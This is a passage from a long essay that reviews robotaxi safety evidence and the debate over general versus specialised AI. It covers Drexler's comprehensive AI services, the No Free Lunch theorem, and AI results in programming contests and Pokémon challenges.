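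Researchers have checked the result in other ways. A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers covered 56.7 million miles and found that the largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at junctions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of newer cars, which have automatic braking and similar aids, the reduction was still 90%. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reports that Teoh and colleagues, in a 2026 analysis for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police. That figure includes crashes that only damaged property, which may explain why it is smaller than Waymo's figures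 for injuries.

Jang also found a reason to discount the injury figures somewhat. About half of the driverless crashes in federal records involved a car with no passenger, so nobody inside could be hurt. Among crashes above a threshold of severity, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cases and 66% of the human ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the 28% rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about two fifths of the gap. Empty cars can't explain Waymo's results for people outside the car, though. The company reports 7 crashes with injured pedestrians, compared with the 93 expected from the benchmark.

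The pattern of crashes is also unusual. In rear-end collisions above Jang's threshold, driverless cars were hit from behind about eight times as often as they hit another vehicle. This may be because they rarely hit what is in front of them, or because they brake in ways that following drivers don't expect. Jang found no sign of unexpected braking in how the cars were moving at impact, but could not rule it out.

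The evidence on deaths is also limited. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock of the research institute RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher than the American average. Waymo's fleet is only now reaching that total.

Waymo's cars also still need human help. They stopped for remote assistance 161,824 times in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hubbard's figures from the California regulator, or about four times for every 100 rides and once every 200 miles. They had 201 collisions in the same period, counting any contact however slight, so they needed help about 800 times as often as they collided with something. If nobody had answered, most of the stops for assistance would probably have ended with a stuck car rather than a crash. Requests for assistance per mile did not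 change between the second and third quarters, while collisions per mile fell to their lowest level in the regulator's seven quarters of comparable published data.

The recalls show where the software is weakest. In mid-2026 Waymo recalled about 4,000 vehicles after 13 incidents in which cars passed signs for closed ramps and entered freeway work zones, according to Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?*. It returned to freeways at the end of July. Between October 1 and November 9, its cars had 11 more incidents in closed lanes. California then barred the cars from its freeways, and Waymo stopped using freeways nationwide. It was still working on a remedy when it announced the two November recalls, one for closed lanes and one for hand signals, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo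 said the closed-lane incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

School buses have been a similar problem. American drivers must stop for a school bus that is letting children on or off, and Austin's school district recorded 19 violations by Waymo cars. Waymo issued a recall in December 2025 and said it had already updated every affected car. Most of the incidents happened after that, so in November 2026 the federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

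### Tesla and Baidu

Tesla sells private owners a Level 2 system called Full Self-Driving and also runs robotaxis. It relies on cameras instead of lidar. This makes the cars cheaper and gives Tesla driving data from a very large number of customers, but the software has to infer distances that lidar would measure.

The private system still needs an attentive driver. In November 2026, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more fatal US crashes in which one of Tesla's assistance systems was reportedly switched on. Such reports don't establish that the software caused the crashes, and the crashes don't count as failures of a driverless system, since the human was supposed to be in charge.

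Tesla's robotaxis began operating in Austin with a safety monitor in each car. Between July and November 2025 they had nine reported crashes in roughly 500,000 miles. Jacobs compares this with one crash per 200,000 miles for human drivers, a figure that allows for unreported crashes. The comparison is unfair to Tesla because robotaxi companies must report even slight damage. Waymo's record in California is a closer match, since the regulator there counts every contact. Tesla had about 18 crashes per million miles, against 6 for Waymo in the third quarter of 2026. The cities and dates differ, and Tesla's mileage is small, but its cars also had monitors aboard to prevent crashes. CBS News reported in *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas* that the Austin total had reached 14 by February 2026.

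Remote operators have also crashed cars. In July 2025 a monitor in Austin asked for help, and a remote operator took control, sped up and drove over the kerb into a metal fence. In January 2026 another remote operator hit a construction barricade at about 9 mph. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026), a blogger critical of Tesla, counts five interventions by remote operators in the latest federal crash reports.

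In autumn 2026 Tesla launched a fully driverless service with the Cybercab, a purpose-built vehicle. The Cybercab had eight crashes in about two months, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Four occurred in driverless service at no more than about 8 km/h, and the two with reported injuries happened in high-speed tests with a driver aboard, according to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*. Calculating a crash rate would require the number of miles driven, which is not available.

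Baidu, the Chinese internet company, runs a robotaxi service called Apollo Go. By October 2026 it had reached 30 cities and driven more than 390 million kilometres (about 242 million miles), according to *百度Q3财报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese report on the company's results. That total is close to Waymo's but not equivalent, because Baidu counts "autonomous" kilometres, which may include distance driven with a human driver in the car. Baidu's cities also include some where it is only testing, such as London and Hong Kong, while Waymo's 14 are open to passengers. Baidu runs a commercial driverless service in Dubai, where it doubled its fleet in the third quarter.

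Baidu describes its safety record as excellent, but the results include no crash rate or human comparison group. Like its American competitors, it has staff on standby. In 2020 it presented a remote-driving service that lets an operator in a control centre take over a car that cannot continue alone.

### Demonstrations and the cost of reliability

Andrej Karpathy led the work on computer vision for Tesla's driver-assistance system from 2017 to 2022. In an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he recalled a flawless demonstration ride around Palo Alto in one of Google's cars in about 2014. The ride made him think the technology was very close, but it took another decade to become a sizeable business.

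Karpathy attributes the delay to the work needed to make a system more reliable, which he measures in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, one that works 99% of the time has two, and one that works 99.9% of the time has three. Each additional nine means a tenth as many failures, and in his experience it takes about as much work as the one before. He estimated that Tesla gained two or three nines during his five years there.

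If he is right, the work needed grows with the logarithm of the improvement. The Autoware planner in the *TeraSim* experiment crashed about 2,200 times as often as a person, and log₁₀(2,200) is about 3.3, so it would need slightly more than three further nines to match human drivers. Yet it would usually look fine in a demonstration. At one crash per 240 miles, it has about a 92% chance of completing a 20-mile trip without a crash, compared with 99.996% for a human driver.

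Even a long run of good rides proves little about severe crashes. A common statistical rule is that if no failure occurs in n miles, one can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n per mile. By this rule, a company would need about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show that its car causes fewer of them than Waymo's human benchmark of 0.21 per million miles.

The idea that each additional nine of reliability (going from 99% to 99.9%, for example) takes the same effort is a practitioner's rule of thumb that nobody has established as a law. A plausible reason for it is that engineers fix the common failures first. The remaining failures are rarer and more varied, so a team must search through more driving to find each one, and each repair prevents fewer crashes. Better tools and larger fleets help offset this, and without them each nine might take more effort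 than the last.

Karpathy applies the same reasoning to AI in general, and especially to software, where a single mistake can expose the data of millions of people. A convincing demonstration of an AI assistant may therefore show only the first nine, or 90% reliability. But tasks differ in how many nines they need. If a person can check a draft translation and discard a bad one, a system that succeeds nine times in ten is already useful. A self-driving car needs more nines because a passenger can't undo a crash. Good demonstrations are therefore weakest as evidence that general ability is imminent for tasks where a failure does serious harm and nobody catches it in time.

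### Driving as a lower bound

Brooks used the slow progress of driverless cars to argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is decades away. He wrote that an AGI with human-level abilities ought to be able to drive a car, since people can. A car can drive itself without general intelligence, so driving is only a lower bound on AGI, and in his view a very low one. Urmson, an enthusiast with long experience, had said that driverless cars would spread over "the next 30 to 50 years", and Brooks concluded that AGI must take at least that long.

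Several readers misunderstood Brooks. Some replied that changes to roads, or cars that communicate with each other, would bring driverless vehicles sooner. Others took him to mean that cars needed AGI. He answered that neither point affected his argument. He had argued that A includes B, B will take decades, and so A will take at least as long.

The logic is sound if AGI includes driving by definition, but the date is weak. A reader pointed out that Urmson had elsewhere predicted small deployments within five years, followed by a gradual spread over 30 to 50 years. On that reading, his figure described how long it would take to replace the world's cars, and a technology can work well for decades before most people use it. Brooks replied that Urmson's figure referred to Level 5. Neither side could settle what Urmson meant, but the small deployments arrived roughly on time, while Level 5 has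 not yet arrived.

The forecast for driving also assumed that driving specialists would have to solve the problem themselves. If somebody built a general system first, by a different route, it would be able to drive, and driving would arrive decades before the specialists expected. Brooks's conclusion would then be wrong even though his logic was correct. For his argument to work, he would have needed a reason to think that researchers must solve driving before they can build AGI.

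Language models developed differently. In 2019 they wrote paragraphs that often became incoherent. In July 2025 general language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a year after the more specialised AlphaProof had helped to win silver. In Jang's crash study, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a general language model, read more than 2,600 written accident reports. In the cases that were checked, it correctly identified whether the crash had happened on a public road over 99% of the time, but the type of crash only 74% of the time. It could read about driving accidents even though it could not drive. Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy can be hard for machines, makes this order of events less surprising.

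This evidence shows that slow progress in driving did not limit progress in mathematics or programming, which are also parts of general intelligence. It does not prove that AGI is near. Brooks can still say that a system that cannot drive falls short of human-level AI, but such a system could do much of the work that people do at desks, so his definition would not do much to reassure someone worried about its effects.

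A newer version of the argument appeared after chatbots became popular. In December 2023, Bouchard asked in *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?* why driving, a relatively narrow problem, remained unsolved if machines were about to solve almost everything. Bouchard expected AI to master driving fairly early in its progress from video games to general ability, but listed reasons this intuition might be wrong.

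Bouchard thought hardware was the most plausible explanation. A language model can run on a building full of computers and take a minute to answer, but a car has to carry and power its own computer and get a decision from it in a fraction of a second. At 40 mph the car travels about 9 metres in half a second, so a better decision that arrives late may be useless.

Bouchard was less convinced that driving lacks training data, since Tesla collects enormous amounts. But the data also has to cover rare events, and most recorded miles are uneventful. A million hours of ordinary commuting may not include a police officer who gives a signal and then steps behind a lorry. Written text covers unusual events better, because people tend to write about them.

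Mistakes are also less tolerable in driving. Companies release language models that make mistakes, then improve the models while millions of people use them, but driverless cars can't learn through repeated crashes. Bouchard noted that Tesla partly avoids this limit because its customers correct the system as they drive. But this works only if the customer notices the mistake in time.

Regulation also separates the two technologies. A language model can reach most of the world on the day of its release, while California approves robotaxis area by area. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles first permitted driverless testing and deployment in April 2018. In April 2026 it made its most significant rule changes since then, adding new enforcement tools and allowing heavy driverless vehicles on the roads, according to a hearing paper from the California State Assembly (2026). Slow expansion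 can therefore reflect regulators' caution as well as the cars' limitations. Regulation does not fully explain it, however, since Waymo has also voluntarily halted services when its cars failed.

Two readers disputed how much the absence of robotaxis revealed. Steven Byrnes pointed out that neural networks had been a minor part of AI research twelve years earlier, so a great deal could change by 2035 even from a weak start. He was arguing against confident scepticism and did not claim that AGI would arrive by then. Chris Leong observed that anyone who had used a chatbot already knew it was unreliable without needing the example of cars.

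People in 14 American cities can now hail a robotaxi. Bouchard's stricter test requires a car that can drive itself wherever and whenever a typical person could, and nobody has built one. The lower-bound argument has therefore lost much of its force against systems that work only with text, but it still has some force against claims that a machine can already do everything people can.

### Driving systems built on general models

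Working robotaxis are not good evidence of general ability either. Waymo achieved its safety record in a restricted domain, with specialised sensors and maps and a staff of remote helpers. The cars' mistakes also suggest limited ability to adapt. A human driver who learns that a closed lane is off limits can usually apply the lesson to a closure that is marked differently. Waymo's engineers had to change the software to keep the cars out of closed lanes, and the problem came back. As with Deep Blue, the engineers do much of the learning.

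This has become less simple since companies began building driving systems on vision-language models, which learn from enormous collections of images and text and can answer questions about pictures. In *EMMA* (2024), Hwang, Xu and colleagues at Waymo adapted Google's Gemini, a general model of this kind, to drive. The model took in camera images, a direction such as "turn left" and the car's recent positions written as text, and output a list of future positions, also as text. When they trained one model on planning, detecting objects and tracing the layout of the road together, it improved at all three.

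*EMMA* was a research system that could process only a few images at a time, could not use lidar or radar, and needed a great deal of computing power. In December 2025 Waymo described a more practical system. One part combines the sensor readings quickly, and a second, trained with the help of Gemini, interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle in a lane that is technically clear. Waymo uses large models to train the smaller ones that run in the car. In February 2026 it also presented a simulator that creates events its fleet has rarely or never encountered. The simulator is based on Genie 3, Google DeepMind's general model for generating interactive scenes.

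The chip company Nvidia took a similar approach in Alpamayo-R1, which it presented in October 2025. The model writes a short explanation of the situation before it chooses a path. Nvidia reported that this improved planning accuracy by up to 12% in difficult cases, compared with a version that produced only the path, and that the model could respond in 99 milliseconds on a computer in a test vehicle. The response time partly answers Bouchard's objection about hardware. However, accuracy here means closeness to a recorded human path, and a gain on that measure falls far short of proving that the model reduces crashes.

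In one respect, these systems weaken the claim that driving is narrow. Their designers turned to general models because ordinary driving data didn't prepare a car for every strange scene. A model that has learned from the web what a fire engine is for, or what a raised palm means, may cope with a situation no car has recorded. If such knowledge proves necessary for the final gains in reliability, then Level 5 driving is closer to a test of general ability than Level 4 driving in a mapped city is.

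There is still little evidence for that. Waymo reached tens of millions of driverless miles before it described this design, so a restricted service did not need it. The closed-lane incidents of 2026 came afterwards, which suggests that giving a car access to general knowledge is not enough to make it use that knowledge reliably. No operator has published crash rates for the same fleet with and without a general model, which would show how much the model contributes.

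The software in a self-driving car may also be able to do fewer tasks than the general model it came from. Gemini can translate a letter and discuss a photograph, but training a copy on driving can weaken its other skills, and the small models that run in the car only need to choose a safe path. Even though these models come from a general one, only testing them can show whether they can do anything besides drive.

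## Why it matters whether one system does the tasks

An observer would learn much more about what else a system might do from watching it drive a car and translate a letter than from watching it only drive. Breadth is also useful in practice, since most jobs require several skills. Some researchers nevertheless think a collection of specialized systems could do everything a general system could, and would do much of it better.

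### How much several passes reveal

Suppose an observer gives a new system a 10% chance of being general. The observer assumes that a general system passes each of four dissimilar tasks with probability 0.8, and that a narrow system passes the one its developers built it for with probability 0.8 and each of the other three with probability 0.05.

The system passes its own task, say chess. Among 1,000 systems like it, 100 would be general, and 80 of those would pass. The other 900 would be narrow, and 720 of those would pass. So 80 of the 800 systems that pass are general, and the observer's estimate is still 10%.

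Suppose the same system also passes tests of driving, translation and bookkeeping. The probability of passing all four tests, including chess, is 0.4096 (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8) for a general system but 0.0001 (0.8 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05) for a narrow chess system. The estimated probability that the system is general therefore rises above 99%.

| Tasks the system has passed | Probability if general | Probability if narrow | Estimate that it is general |
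|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.8 | 0.8 | 10% |
| Chess and driving | 0.64 | 0.04 | 64% |
| Chess, driving and translation | 0.512 | 0.002 | 96.6% |
| All four | 0.4096 | 0.0001 | 99.8% |

Each task other than chess that the system passes multiplies the odds that it is general by 16, because a general system is 16 times as likely to pass as one that isn't (0.8 ÷ 0.05). A failure changes the odds less, because a general system still fails a fifth of the time. If the system passes the first three tasks and fails bookkeeping, the estimated probability that it is general is still 86%.

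These large updates depend on one system passing all four tasks. If four different systems each pass the task they were built for, the estimate for each one stays at 10%.

### When tasks only look different

The calculation also assumes that the tasks require different abilities. Suppose instead that they are multiple-choice exams in law, medicine, history and physics, and that the longest answer is usually correct. A program that always picks the longest answer might pass each exam with probability 0.8. This narrow program is then as likely as a general system to pass all four, so the estimate goes back to 10%.

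An observer rarely knows whether such a shortcut exists, but suspecting one is enough to change the estimate. If one narrow system in ten has a shortcut that works on all four exams, four passes raise the estimate to only 53%. More exams of the same kind, however many, would barely raise it further. One pass on a task where the shortcut is useless, such as driving, would raise it to about 95%, so a single different task can be stronger evidence than any number of similar ones.

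Existing tests of language models overlap a great deal in what they measure. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 83 models on 49 benchmarks, or standard tests. Two underlying factors accounted for over 90% of the variation in scores, and results on five benchmarks could predict the other 44 to within about 7 points. When Karten and colleagues added the models' results in battles from the video game Pokémon, the same two factors explained only 27% of the variation in those results.

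They conclude that the battles measure abilities that the usual tests miss. But only 16 models had scores on both, and the benchmark that matched the battles best had a fairly strong rank correlation of 0.77 with them (1 would mean exactly the same order). Scores can move together because the tests share a shortcut or because the models differ in a general ability that helps with all of them.

The choice between "general" and "narrow" is also a simplification. A bundle of four specialist systems would pass all four tasks and fail a fifth. A system whose developers knew the tasks beforehand might do the same, as Chollet's objection implies. Passing four known tasks is strong evidence that a system isn't limited to one task, but it cannot distinguish a general system from one prepared for those four.

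### Jobs combine skills

An insurance claims handler reads letters, telephones customers, compares photographs with repair bills and decides when a case is unusual enough to need a lawyer. Even if a separate program could do each of these tasks well, somebody would still have to work out which program a case needs, carry information between programs and deal with whatever none of them covers.

Written job descriptions understate this problem. El-Mhamdi and colleagues cite workplace studies that repeatedly found that people do more than their prescribed tasks. They also mention Polanyi's paradox, that people know more than they can put into words. An employer who buys a specialised system for each of a job's official tasks will therefore probably leave gaps. El-Mhamdi and colleagues still favour specialised systems, and hold that the usual complaints about narrow work, such as boredom and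 loss of purpose, apply to people and not to algorithms.

A single system has an advantage because it can use one skill to check or extend another. If it can read a repair bill in Polish and estimate the cost of a car door, it can flag an implausible price that a translation program would simply translate. It can read the manual for unfamiliar software and then use the software. It may cope with a task that nobody prepared for, such as interpreting a customer's hand-drawn map of an accident. None of this is guaranteed, and a general system with poor judgement might be worse than a single-task system that rejects the map and alerts a person.

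Automating tasks can eliminate jobs even when no single system can do a whole job. Suppose ten claims handlers each spend 90% of their time on work that specialised programs can take over. The remaining work adds up to one full-time job. If the firm can give all of it to one person, it no longer needs the other nine.

Generality matters more for the tenth job automated than for the first, and it affects how quickly automation spreads. With specialist systems, each occupation needs new software, so a breakthrough in insurance may have no effect on accountancy. An improvement to a general system could reach both in the same month. Forecasters who treat a list of milestones as the record of one system would therefore overestimate how fast automation will spread, and those who assume that every system is narrow could fail to anticipate an improvement that reaches many occupations at once.

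### Anticipating risks

Testers can list what a narrow system does and look for ways it could go wrong. A translation program may get the dose wrong in a medical leaflet, but it will not break into a computer network. Testers cannot list everything a general system does, and some of its dangers come from combinations of skills. Finding software flaws and writing persuasive emails both have legitimate uses, but a system that can do both could trick an employee into opening a message that exploits a flaw. Ten skills make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so a tester who checks each skill separately leaves most possibilities unexamined.

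Specialist programs can produce the same combinations if someone connects them. The danger depends partly on whether the programs can call on one another and partly on whether they share one set of weights. A failure can also spread between connected services. El-Mhamdi and colleagues give the example of a 2023 intrusion into Microsoft's cloud systems, after which customers could be at risk even if they used only some of the company's services.

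The same researchers complain that the European Union's AI Act restricts some specialised models more than models sold as general. They compare this to giving a family doctor more freedom to operate on eyes than an eye specialist has. The comparison works well for dangers that come from an open-ended range of uses, but less well where the use itself is sensitive. A narrow program that decides who gets a loan may do more damage than a general one used to draft party invitations.

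### Many services in place of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) describes how a collection of specialized AI systems could match a general agent, an idea he calls comprehensive AI services (CAIS). He uses "service" for any task people value AI for doing, such as driving a car, designing a spacecraft or proving a theorem. No single service needs every ability, but the collection must be able to grow because people will keep wanting new services.

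Drexler's solution is to make development a service as well. Some systems would interpret a customer's request, and others would propose a design, build and test a new specialist, and improve it using feedback. AI already does part of this work for human engineers. If AI eventually did all of it, the collection of systems could gain any ability that a general agent could. Drexler therefore treats "comprehensive" in Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) as equivalent to "general" in AGI. Another service would coordinate the rest behind a single interface, so a customer might not notice that many systems were involved.

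He argues that a single agent would be no simpler than separate services, because it would need the same abilities and the same means of acquiring new ones, and that it would be harder to inspect. With separate services, engineers can test each part, compare rival versions and use one system to check another's work for errors. A service can also use broad knowledge to do a narrow job. For example, knowing some chemistry and history helps a translation-only system choose the right words.

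This case is strong because it accepts the appeal of general systems and offers the same benefits another way, but it explains less about coordination. In the insurance office, the coordinating service would have to understand any claim well enough to decide which specialists the claim needs. If it could do that for unfamiliar claims, it would be fairly general. Drexler could divide coordination into smaller services, but something would still have to divide up a problem that nobody had seen before.

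It also matters how quickly a collection of specialist systems can add a new one. A claims handler who gets a strange case has to deal with it that afternoon, so a collection could replace her if it can build and test a new specialist within minutes, but not if that takes six months. Drexler also calls the practical incentives for building self-directed general agents surprisingly weak, but some customers would want such an agent because they don't want to choose the services themselves. An example is someone who wants to tell a program to earn money and leave the rest to it.

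Since 2019, companies have often used one language model for translation, summaries and programming, whereas Drexler's account suggests they would use a separate specialist system for each. But they give the model different instructions and tools for each product, so his account fits the products better than the weights inside them.

Drexler warns that services could help people build dangerous agents, strengthen malicious users and make harmful products more addictive. He also thinks interactions among services might produce agent-like behaviour that nobody intended, and he calls for more research on how to prevent it. Proving that no single service is general would therefore not be enough to show that the whole collection is safe.

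### Are people general?

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) reject generality as a goal altogether. Their co-author Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, called general intelligence "complete BS" in December 2025, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

Goldfeder and colleagues begin with people, the usual example of general intelligence. Drawing on Moravec's paradox, they argue that people are good at what mattered to survival and don't notice how much lies outside that range. Magnus Carlsen is widely considered the best chess player ever, yet he loses to programs that are fairly easy to write. They conclude that humans are bad at chess and Carlsen is just much better than other humans. Bats and other animals navigate by echo far better than people. In their view, humans are specialists who adapt extremely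 well within a limited range.

The chess example is about how well a person can do one task, which is different from how many tasks the person can do. Carlsen can also cook, argue and learn to use a new telephone, so losing to a chess program does not make him narrower than the program. The example does show that human performance is a poor upper limit for machines, a point Goldfeder and colleagues need for their own proposal.

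In December, Hassabis of DeepMind replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, which would act well in every environment that a computer could simulate. Hassabis made the weaker claim that brains are "extremely general" because, given enough time, memory and data, they can in principle learn anything computable. Elon Musk agreed with him. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

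Both sides have a point, but they are talking about different sets of tasks. An ability that would take a million years to acquire is of little use, so Hassabis's appeal to unlimited time does not settle how general people are in practice. But most of the problems that people cannot handle never arise. A person who can learn most jobs in an economy is general in a sense that matters to employers, even if those jobs cover almost none of the tasks that are mathematically possible.

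Hassabis was arguing that general intelligence is possible and did not claim to have built it. In January 2026 he said that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune (2026). Oriol Vinyals, who helps lead Google's Gemini programme, similarly thinks that the models' reasoning keeps getting more general but that they still can't learn from experience, as The Decoder reported. That inability is close to the weakness that most concerns Goldfeder and colleagues.

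### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 for search and optimisation methods. No method does better than any other when results are averaged over every possible problem. A similar result holds for learning.

Four cases can each be labelled "yes" or "no", which gives 16 possible labellings. A program is given the labels of the first three cases and must predict the fourth. Whatever those three labels are, exactly two of the 16 labellings fit them, one with "yes" for the fourth case and one with "no". Any prediction is therefore right for one and wrong for the other. On average over all 16 labellings, a sophisticated program does no better than one that always answers "no".

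A method can beat guessing only if some labellings are more likely than others. The theorem rules out a system that excels at every task, which is a problem for any definition of general intelligence that covers all computable tasks.

Averaged over every possible way of labelling a set of cases, neither a specialist nor a general system does better than guessing. But nearly all of those labellings are as disorderly as a long series of coin tosses. With ten yes-or-no features, for example, there are 1,024 cases and about 10³⁰⁸ ways to label them. Real tasks share regularities. Objects stay where they are unless something moves them, and similar causes usually have similar effects. A general method that makes good use of such regularities can beat a specialised one that doesn't, so the average doesn't show that specialists beat general systems at the tasks people care about.

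The theorem also applies to superhuman adaptable intelligence, the goal that Goldfeder and colleagues propose. They define it as the ability to adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. Such a system is possible only because they limit the tasks to those that humans can do or that are useful. Hassabis can limit general intelligence in the same way. They would object that the word "general" no longer fits, which is a disagreement about naming.

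Goldfeder and colleagues also argue from finite resources, which is separate from the theorem and more persuasive. A system that divides a fixed amount of energy over an infinite number of tasks has almost nothing left for each, and a finite list also forces it to divide its energy. They compare AI systems to organisms, whose success in one habitat makes them weaker in others, and to firms that fail when a rival serves their customers better. They also mention negative transfer between tasks. Their main example from AI is AlphaFold, which DeepMind designed to predict the shapes of proteins and which set a new standard of accuracy. They doubt that a system that also had to fold laundry would match it.

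Whether specialists use fewer resources depends on how much the tasks share. Suppose each of ten tasks needs 10 units of its own training, and all ten also need the same 50 units of background training, such as learning to read. Training ten separate specialists takes 600 units, while training one system that learns the background once takes 150. A customer who wants only one of the tasks should still prefer the specialist, which takes 60 units. If the tasks share nothing, as is nearly true of predicting protein structures and folding laundry, the single system saves nothing and may also suffer from negative transfer. Summarising a report and translating it have much more in common.

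Some models send each request to a specialised subset of their own parameters. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as a victory for specialisation, and they accept that such a model might match AlphaFold at proteins while doing other work. This concession narrows the disagreement, because anyone who defines a system by its weights would call that one system doing many tasks.

Goldfeder and colleagues prefer to measure how fast a system learns something new, because checklists of skills never end and reward systems for what they already know. Their measure suits a changing economy and Drexler's collection of services, whose usefulness would be limited by its ability to add new ones. But a tester still has to choose the tasks on which to measure speed and, as in Chollet's definition, allow for what the system already knew. Goldfeder and colleagues also leave open how to decide which tasks are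 useful. In the extreme case, their measure rewards generality, since a system that can do an unfamiliar task immediately has an adaptation time of zero.

### A programming contest

*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes three OpenAI systems, which allow an unusual comparison between a tailored system and a more general one. The first, o1, is a language model trained to reason at length before answering. The second, o1-ioi, is a version of o1 adapted for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students. The third, o3, is a later reasoning model without a contest strategy designed by people.

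OpenAI made o1-ioi by training o1 further on hard programming problems and adding a procedure for choosing which answers to submit. Contest problems consist of subtasks that earn separate points. The system wrote 10,000 programs for each subtask, ran them on 256 test inputs it had generated, and grouped programs that gave the same outputs. It then ranked the groups and submitted up to 50 answers, the limit for human contestants. OpenAI tuned the ranking on problems from earlier contests.

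Tailoring helped considerably on Codeforces, a website that hosts programming contests and rates the competitors:

| System | Codeforces rating | Percentile among competitors |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | 89th |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 93rd |
| o1-ioi, with its full procedure | 2214 | 98th |
| o3 | 2724 | 99.8th |

The results at the IOI were similar. In the live contest, o1-ioi scored 213 points out of 600, around the middle of the field. Random choices from the programs it wrote would have averaged 156. OpenAI later ran o3 on the same problems. o3 wrote about 1,000 programs for each problem, and OpenAI again submitted 50, this time the ones on which o3 had spent the most computation. It scored 395.64, above the gold-medal threshold of about 360.

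During training, o3 also learned to check its own work in a way that resembled part of the hand-made procedure. For some problems, it wrote a second program that was slow but simple enough to trust, then compared the two programs' answers on small cases. Its designers had not told it to use one skill to check another in this way.

OpenAI concludes that more training can replace strategies designed by people. The comparison supports that, but it was not a fair test of generality against specialisation, because o3 was a generation newer than o1-ioi, the tailored version of o1. o3 had much more training than o1, and the version used for the IOI problems also had newer training data. Tailoring raised o1's rating by 541 points, slightly more than the further 510 points that separated o1-ioi from o3. Nobody reported results for a tailored o3.

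Tailoring a system to the contest remained useful afterwards. Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems with gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. Like o1-ioi, their system generates many programs, groups them by behaviour and ranks them before submitting a few. A team without access to the best general model could partly close the gap with a procedure built for the contest.

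### Battles and speedruns in Pokémon

Specialists did better in the PokéAgent Challenge, which Karten and colleagues ran from July to December 2025 with more than 100 teams. In Pokémon, players collect creatures and make them fight. The challenge had separate contests for battling and for exploring the game's world. In a battle, both sides choose their moves at the same time, and chance affects the outcome. Much of the opponent's team is hidden at first, so players have to guess what the opponent has, unlike in chess.

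Teams using reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and reward, or game search took all 16 places in the battling finals. Thirteen of them had built on learning programs that the organisers supplied, along with records of 4 million human battles and 18 million artificial ones. When the organisers tested language models, they had to allow almost unlimited thinking time because the usual 60 to 90 seconds was too short. Each model also had a harness that translated the game into text.

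The losing models still had an advantage the rankings did not measure. *Large Language Models as Pokémon Battle Agents* (December 2025) notes that reinforcement learning for such games needs long training and carefully designed rewards, and that the resulting programs adapt poorly. The language models it tested played without any training for the task.

A general model can also be one part of a specialised system. *PokéChamp* (2025) puts a language model inside a search that looks ahead through possible moves, much as a chess program does. With a small open model, it won 64% of its battles against the previous best language-model player, which used the much more capable GPT-4o. The search made up for the weaker model, so the result is weak evidence of what either model could do alone.

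In the exploring contest, the aim was to reach and beat the first major opponent in *Pokémon Emerald* as quickly as possible:

| Player | Time |
|---|---|
| Best human player | 18 minutes |
| Winning team | 40 minutes 13 seconds |
| Average human player | 1 hour 22 minutes |
| Best system relying on a language model and harness | 1 hour 29 minutes |

Language models with no harness made essentially no progress. Language models were slow partly because the game kept running while a model was generating its next action. One language-model team finished in 649 actions, compared with the winner's 1,608, but came fifth on time because it took much longer over each action.

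Newer general models have not closed the gap with expert humans. In *SpeedrunBench* (2026), which uses *Pokémon Blue*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge in 160,021 frames of game time, about four times the human record of roughly 40,435. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 283,474 frames and Grok 4.6 took 477,140. The winner of the 2025 challenge was 2.2 times slower than the best human there, although the comparison is rough because the games and timing methods differ.

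The 2025 winner was a fast, narrow player, but a general model helped build it. The team, called Heatz, had a language model divide the route into smaller goals and write a program for each. The team then trained neural networks to imitate those programs and improved the networks through reinforcement learning. The language model's role was much like the one Drexler expected development services to play.

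## How one system learns many tasks

Developers have two main ways to get one system to do many tasks. They can train a single network on examples of every task, or train a model on very broad data and describe each task to it in words when they need it done. Either way, the system uses the same weights for every task, even though different tasks may need different weight values.

### One network, several losses

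A network learns a task by reducing its loss, a number that measures how wrong its answers are. The gradient of the loss shows which direction of change in each parameter would raise the loss, and each training step moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

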